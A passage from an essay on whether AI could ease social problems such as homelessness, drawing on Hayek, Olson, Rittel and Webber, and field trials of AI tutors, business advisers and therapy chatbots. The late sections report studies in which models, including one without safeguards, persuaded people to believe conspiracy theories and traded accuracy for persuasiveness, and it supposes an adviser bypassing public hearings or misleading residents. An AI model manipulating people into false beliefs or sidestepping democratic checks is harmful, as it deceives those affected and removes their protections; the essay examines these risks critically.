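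A housing adviser could do something similar by listening to every call between caseworkers and landlords, if they agreed. But some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. A landlord may not know whether he would accept a particular tenant until he meets her. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes this as the difference between solving a known problem and discovering knowledge, and acknowledges that its own simulated planners don't yet face a common problem of discovery.

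People may also keep what they know to themselves. An estate agent who tells the council about every upcoming vacancy may have nothing left to sell. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes letting each employee's AI agent exchange know-how with colleagues' agents directly, while the employee keeps control of the data. A prototype ran as designed, but this didn't show that people who hoard knowledge would start sharing it.

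A network of local agents would fit Hayek's argument better than one central planner, because each agent could work for someone who knows the area. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig instead expect a move towards larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They say that early evidence mostly supports this, and warn that political power could also become more concentrated. If so, AI might get round the limit Hayek identified by moving decisions away from the people they affect, which would make it harder to keep the adviser working for the whole city.

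### Olson and the public hearing

People can fully understand a problem, agree on the remedy, and still not act. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group gets a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. This incentive is strongest in large groups, because each member's share of the benefit is small. Large groups tend to organise only if somebody forces members to contribute or rewards them individually for it.

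Suppose a developer wants to build a block of flats that would cost each of 100 neighbours £2,000 in lost property value and save each of the city's 100,000 renters £5. The renters would gain £500,000 in total, and the neighbours would lose £200,000. Attending the public hearing takes an evening worth £50, and one more person on either side shifts the chance of approval by three percentage points. Attending is therefore worth £60 to a neighbour (3% of £2,000) and 15p to a renter (3% of £5). The neighbours turn up, the renters stay at home, and the council hears almost entirely from opponents.

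Nobody in this story has made a mistake, so understanding the renters better would not by itself change the result. This difficulty is more specific than the one facing the ten districts that each refuse to host a shelter. It explains how a small group can defeat a much larger one that has more to gain in total.

AI could help by making it cheaper to take part. If a renter's AI agent could read the plans and send in a comment for 10p, the 15p benefit would justify it. The advantage would shrink as more people joined in, because one comment among 50,000 hardly matters. The neighbours would have agents too, and the council might start ignoring comments it thinks a machine wrote.

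A cleverer solution would be for the renters to pay the neighbours for their loss. Taking £2 from each renter would cover the loss exactly, and taking £3 would leave each neighbour £1,000 ahead and each renter £2 ahead. An AI adviser could work out the amounts and draft the agreement. But every renter would prefer to let the others pay, so, like the deal between the ten districts, the agreement would need somebody to enforce it, probably through a tax.

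### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel, who taught design, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning, doubted in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that social policy problems have solutions. They called the problems that science handles well "tame" and policy problems "wicked", meaning resistant to scientific treatment, not morally bad.

A chess problem is tame. Everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate, and a player can try a move on a spare board and take it back. Homelessness has neither feature. One official may describe it as a shortage of cheap flats and another as a failure to treat addiction, and each description suggests a different remedy. FoAM reproduces part of Rittel and Webber's list of the characteristics of such problems. One is that planners never reach a point where they can stop because the job is done. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false. Every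 attempt also has consequences that planners can't undo. If a city builds a huge shelter in the wrong place, it can't erase the building and the residents' anger before trying again.

Rittel and Webber argued that it makes no sense to speak of an "optimal solution" to a social problem without heavy qualifications, partly because people in a diverse society disagree about what is fair. If they were right, the strong version of the claim is doubtful no matter how much an AI system knows. The weak version could still be true, since they allowed that one policy can be better than another.

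They also seem to have overstated their case. Smallpox eradication was a policy problem that took governments, budgets and public cooperation, and it had a clear stopping point. Many wicked problems also contain tame parts. The city may never agree on what counts as solving homelessness, but it can agree that a 40-page form is too long, or that nobody should lose a flat because a payment arrived late.

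Intelligence could reduce some of the other difficulties over time. A council could use AI to compare several descriptions of the problem before committing to one, or to plan small, reversible pilots. Smith suggests that society may have patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. Like Hibbard, he gives the example of language, which machines learned from real text after hand-written rules had failed. If social problems have such patterns, planners could learn more from each attempt than Rittel and Webber thought possible. Whether they do is an open question, and AI would have far fewer examples of housing policies to learn from than it had of language.

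### How quickly institutions change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society contains many patterns of this kind for a better forecaster to find. In a passage that Smith quotes, they argue that much of the error in predicting social events is irreducible because chance plays a large part in the events. They think trained people are already close to the limit at tasks such as forecasting elections, so they don't expect AI to do meaningfully better. Researchers can test this prediction by scoring forecasts. If it is right, the adviser's millions of copies still couldn't tell the council who will win the next election, or whether the winner will keep the housing budget.

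Their best-known argument is about how quickly AI will have effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people start using the products and then change how they work. A model can score well on a test long before anyone has built a product that helps a caseworker, and a housing department can buy that product long before it reorganises to benefit from it. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades.

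Electricity shows why this can take so long. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. Owners had first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The bigger benefits came after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the work. According to a reviewer in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can speed up this kind of change just by buying more chips.

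Smith's description of life in mid-2026 is consistent with theirs. He considered AI already smarter than people in many respects, and most people used it daily, yet they lived much as before. He reports that the writer Ruxandra Teslo attributes this to governance and other frictions, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The difference matters for the bottleneck premise because the benefits of today's systems are mostly still to come if frictions are the cause, but many may never arrive if returns are diminishing.

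One argument for faster change is that AI can also help new technology spread. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factory, an AI system can draft the new procedures, train the staff and answer their questions. Very effective products can also move through institutions faster. Amodei notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and argues that part of the normal delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. If he is right, better inventions would shorten some of the delays that seem purely bureaucratic.

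Some sceptics think this kind of reasoning treats institutions merely as obstacles to be removed. beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) quotes the scholars Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who mock the idea of AGI as a substance that dissolves "the dross and cruft of human institutions". A planning hearing slows down building, but it also lets a family object before the city demolishes their home. An adviser that found a way around the hearing would remove that protection along with the delay.

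Amodei's distinction between individual and collective decisions helps predict where diffusion will be slow. Individuals tend to adopt new health and consumer technologies eventually, even when opposing them is popular. The technologies that get badly stuck, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. For example, a patient can start taking a better antidepressant once regulators have approved it and a doctor has prescribed it, even if the neighbours disapprove. But if the neighbours oppose a cheap, well-designed block of flats, which needs the council's permission, they can vote for councillors who would refuse it.

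## What happens when AI is used on social problems

Most field tests of AI so far are more like the antidepressant than the block of flats, because people can use the AI without needing their neighbours to agree. Researchers offer an AI system to students, shopkeepers or patients who are willing to try it, and check whether they end up better off than similar people without it. These tests are good evidence about the weak version of the claim, that AI could reduce social problems under good conditions. They also provide evidence about one part of the uptake premise, which is whether people use a system once they have it.

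### Drawing lots

Suppose 100 homeless people sign up for the city's housing adviser, and 40 of them have a home six months later. The council can't credit the adviser with all 40 homes, because some of them would have found one anyway. Comparing them with people who didn't sign up wouldn't help much, since those who sign up may be healthier or more organised to begin with.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the adviser. The council would let 50 of the 100 people use it and leave the other 50 with the usual service, so the two groups would differ at the start only by chance. If 23 people in the first group find homes and 17 in the second, the best estimate is that the adviser helped six more people find homes, though with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. The council should count everyone offered the adviser, including people who never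 open the app, because it will be paying for them too.

Researchers usually report the effects of school trials in standard deviations (SD), the same scale as Cohen's d. An effect of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the year group to ahead of about 60% of it.

### Three trials in schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a test of an AI tutor in after-school English sessions in Benin City, Nigeria. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a newer trial in ordinary maths lessons in Sierra Leone. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) studies software that marks practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam.

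| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,328 in 9 schools | 1,763 in 12 schools | About 19,000 in 178 schools |
| AI system | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | An automated essay marker, older than ChatGPT |
| Use | Twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024 | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks in 2025 | Practice essays during the 2019 school year |
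| Comparison group | Normal schooling, no extra sessions | Normal maths lessons | Normal schooling, no essay marker |
| Gain | 0.24 SD in English | 0.26 SD in maths | About 0.1 SD in essay writing |

For comparison, De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median education programme in poorer countries raised test scores by 0.10 SD.

The Nigerian result is hard to interpret, partly because students in the AI group got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English and the comparison group got none. An ordinary homework club might have produced some of the same gain. Also, only 64% of the AI group and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit when they recalculated the effect under cautious assumptions about the missing students. But when they left out the largest school, the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills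 and AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. I would ignore their projection that a full school year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, because it extends a six-week trend to 36 weeks.

In Sierra Leone's trial, the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so students got no extra hours, and teachers in both groups had the same training. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test, 93% of those who enrolled. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

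Stronger students benefited more. Each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score added about 0.2 SD to the gain. A student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained about 0.06 SD, compared with 0.45 SD for a student who started one above. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among stronger and better-off students. Google and Fab AI don't expect more capable models alone to fix this. They suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold the weaker students back.

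The Brazilian trial is the oldest and used the crudest AI, but it is the only one that changed what a government did. Ferman and colleagues tested one version of the software with paid human graders and one without, and scores rose by the same amount with both. Teachers with either version discussed more essays individually with their students, probably because they spent less time marking. The state of Espírito Santo then offered the cheaper version, without human graders, to every final-year student in its public schools, according to *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills* by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials.

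### Advice for shopkeepers

Running a small business is more open-ended than an English lesson, and the results are less encouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the other half got a standard business guide. The researchers asked both groups about their sales and profits four times over about two months in 2023.

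On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But among owners whose businesses were performing below the median at the start, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Owners who started above the median may have gained about 15%, although the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

Otis and colleagues first thought that struggling owners had asked about harder problems, such as a shop that had lost most of its customers. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the gap appeared to come instead from the advice that owners chose to follow, rather than from the questions or answers. Their appendix contrasts generic advice to cut prices, which can wipe out a thin profit, with advice that suits a particular shop, such as renting new gaming accessories.

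This suggests that advice may not help poor people most, because the owners who gain by picking the one good suggestion out of five may be those who needed it least. A current model would presumably make fewer bad suggestions than GPT-4 did, but it would still have to find out what the shop pays for its stock, and the owner would still have to decide what to do. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI* describes a larger trial, now under way, of spoken training and an AI voice adviser with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania.

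### Therapy and loneliness

The best-known trial of AI therapy tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on examples of established psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes a study of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot straight away, with daily prompts for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31% and concerns about eating by 19%.

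These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 7.9 points among the depressed Therabot users and by about 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. So Therabot probably caused a bit less than half of its users' improvement, which is still a large effect for a cheap treatment.

Reviews that combine many trials find smaller benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, but eight studies showed no significant effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar effect on depression among teenagers and young adults. Chatbots that choose from existing replies did best, while results for generative ones like Therabot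 varied too much to be conclusive.

It is easy to do better than a waiting list, and people who know they are waiting may expect to feel no better. But many patients do face a waiting list, and for someone with no chance of seeing a therapist, the comparison is fair. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The Dartmouth researchers also warn that such chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis if no clinician is monitoring them.

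*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied loneliness among 981 adults who used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. They randomly assigned people to type or talk to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

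People who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end of the trial and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether having one is better than having none. For the cider drinker, a chatbot that is available at six in the evening might get him past the craving, or it might replace the two pints with his friends. A trial would have to measure friendships as well as symptoms to find out which.

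### Did understanding people make the difference?

Trials on false beliefs offer the most direct evidence about why AI helps, because researchers can vary the information the system has about a person and what its replies may contain. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Beliefs changed much less among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

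The model answered the reasons each believer had given, but its understanding of that person doesn't seem to have been enough to persuade them. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that the conversations stopped working when they told the model to persuade without facts and evidence.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports similar results from a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. Less than half of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

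AI can also persuade people to believe falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar results. The model was much less persuasive in arguing for conspiracies when told to use only accurate information, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

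Understanding still matters, since a model has to follow what somebody is saying before it can find the relevant fact. But most of the benefit seems to come from cheap information, given patiently and on demand. Brazil's essay marker is an extreme case, because scores rose even though critics quoted by Ferman and colleagues call such systems "completely blind to meaning". The Sierra Leone tutor did more, asking guiding questions in 76% of its messages and giving direct solutions in only 2%. That is good teaching, but the trial couldn't show how much of the gain depended on adapting to each student.

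A trial could separate the effect of understanding a person from the effect of good advice in general. One group would get advice based on a long interview with each person, and the other would get equally good advice that didn't draw on the interview. If both groups did equally well, the model premise would matter less to the weak version of the claim than optimists suppose, and AI might help people even if the premise is false.

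### Studying a moving target

The Nigerian and Kenyan trials used GPT-4, which is now long out of date, and trials of AI generally have this problem. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) estimates that about one in five newly registered economics trials now involves AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The average planned trial takes about 11 months, and leading companies release more than three generations of models in that time.

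An old success is better evidence about current models than an old failure. If GPT-4 could help teach English in Benin City, a newer model probably can too, unless its developers have made it worse in some other way, such as more sycophantic. The Kenyan result is much weaker evidence about what a 2026 model would do for a struggling shop. Findings about people also stay relevant longer than findings about models. *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a World Bank blog post by the researchers behind the Nigerian study, lists flooding, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs among the reasons students missed sessions, and a better chatbot wouldn't remove those obstacles.

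People in comparison groups increasingly use AI too. In Kenya, 38% of the owners who got only the business guide already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial measured what a special adviser added to the tools people already used. As more people use AI, a trial could find no effect because the comparison group has an equally good chatbot. The Center for Global Development compares this to handing out internet access by lottery in a country where everyone is getting online.

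It also suggests that results may depend more on the team running a project than on which AI product they choose. To test which results would hold up without experts in charge, it proposes adding a third group that gets a version a government could afford, perhaps with a cheaper model and run by an ordinary official. The Sierra Leone trial dealt with changing technology by letting students switch to the new Gemini when Google released it, as any school would. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of one model, but makes the results more useful for judging the service.

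Some researchers want to keep full trials but run them in a cycle. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends measuring the overall benefit once, using quick comparisons to choose between later versions, and repeating the full trial when enough has changed. Brookings' *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* is more doubtful about trials, because they assume a stable product and schools can't wait years for an answer. The cycle seems better for a housing adviser, because a quick comparison can show which version gets more replies from landlords but not whether tenants are still housed two years later.

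### Two hundred applicants and fifty flats

A trial can correctly find that AI helps the people who use it and still mislead a council about what will happen if everybody gets it. Suppose 200 homeless people apply for 50 flats, and the council gives half of them an AI system that writes excellent applications. Thirty of the 100 people with the system get a flat, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. The trial would show that the system makes a person 50% more likely to get a flat, but giving it to all 200 applicants would still leave only 50 flats to share among them.

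The council is pleased and gives the system to everyone. There are still only 50 flats, so 50 people get one and 150 don't, as before. Some of the 30 people who did well in the trial had got flats that would otherwise have gone to the other group.

Something like this has happened with help for job seekers. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that varied the share of young job seekers who got help across 235 areas of France. The programme helped people find work, but partly at the expense of other job seekers. A council could check its housing adviser the same way before buying it for everyone, by drawing lots for whole areas as well as for individuals.

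Brazil's essay scores raise the same problem. The software closed about 9% of the gap between public and private schools, which could move some university places to poorer students, but it doesn't create any places, and private schools can buy software too. In Kenya, a shop that gains 15% may be taking customers from the shop next door. Learning to write and recovering from depression are different, because one person can do either without making it harder for anyone else.

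A benefit has to reach people before it can reduce a social problem. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people in a region have depression, 30% try a therapy chatbot, half of those keep using it, and a quarter of the regular users recover who otherwise wouldn't have. Any health minister should want a service that produces those 3,750 extra recoveries, but they amount to less than 4% of the people with depression.

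Random assignment may not be possible for the largest problems. In *More evidence won't save development*, Moss lists questions that trials can't answer, including how to make poor countries rich and how to build political coalitions for reform. The strong version of the claim depends heavily on questions like these. None of these AI trials shows a substantial reduction in poverty, mental illness or conflict across a whole society, but they were too small and too short to show one. The missing result is therefore mostly a gap in the evidence and only a slight reason for pessimism.

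### Who takes it up

Use was highest where an institution made AI part of the daily routine. In Sierra Leone, teachers told students to use Gemini in maths lessons, and 69% of students in the AI classrooms reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. This surprised Google and Fab AI because voluntary use of new tools often stays around 5%, but use in these lessons wasn't voluntary. In Nigeria, where the sessions took place after school, about half of the eligible students said they were interested, and those who won a place attended 72% of the sessions on average.

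Kenyan business owners could ask their AI adviser anything at any hour, and the researchers sent them regular reminders. About 15% never asked it a business question, and the rest typically asked about one a week. Users of the therapy chatbot Therabot were keener, averaging about six hours of use, according to Jacobson in The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. They had answered an advertisement for the study, so they were probably more willing to use it than most patients.

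Espírito Santo better shows what happens after the researchers leave. J-PAL reports that an average of 50% of students across the state submitted essays through the software in 2022, and 60% in 2023. The trial had taken place in favourable conditions, since 93% of its schools had broadband, compared with 80% across the state, and only one was rural (Vota, 2026, *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*). Such uptake also needs a government that wants the result. The Center for Global Development found that only 10.7% of AI trials involved a government, compared with 14.1% of all trials.

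People can use AI and still distrust it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Someone who is concerned may still ask a chatbot about a rash, but the concern matters more when a council wants AI to help decide who gets a flat, because residents can vote against that.

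### The right to refuse

Amodei calls one version of this the "opt-out problem". He worries that the people least able to make good decisions may refuse the technology that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. He doesn't dwell on the difficulty seen in the trials, where weaker students and struggling shopkeepers accepted the technology and still gained less than others or ended up worse off. Getting everybody to opt in would not have closed those gaps.

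Amodei doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people into accepting AI's benefits. He would rather improve their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. This is reasonable, but the belief trials show that it could easily go wrong, because a system that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can also persuade residents to support a bad housing plan, and they may not notice that they are being misled.

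Accuracy is therefore necessary but not enough. The drinks company's six o'clock discount code would exploit the cider drinker even if every word of it were true. A health service that uses the same forecast to get him to sign up for treatment at his lowest moment has a better aim but still bypasses his judgment. It could instead tell him on Sunday morning what the treatment involves, including its drawbacks, and leave him alone if he says no.

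The council could also pressure him without ordering him to do anything, for example by paying his rent only if he talks to a therapy chatbot every day. He could refuse, but he would then have to sleep outside. Forcing someone is easier to justify when refusal endangers other people, as with quarantine for a deadly infection, than when it mainly endangers the person refusing. His drinking mostly harms himself, and there is little evidence that a chatbot would help with it.

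His refusal may also be sensible. If he won't talk to the chatbot because his housing officer can read the transcripts, the council shouldn't respond with a more persuasive message. It could keep the transcripts private, offer him a human counsellor instead, and ask him again.
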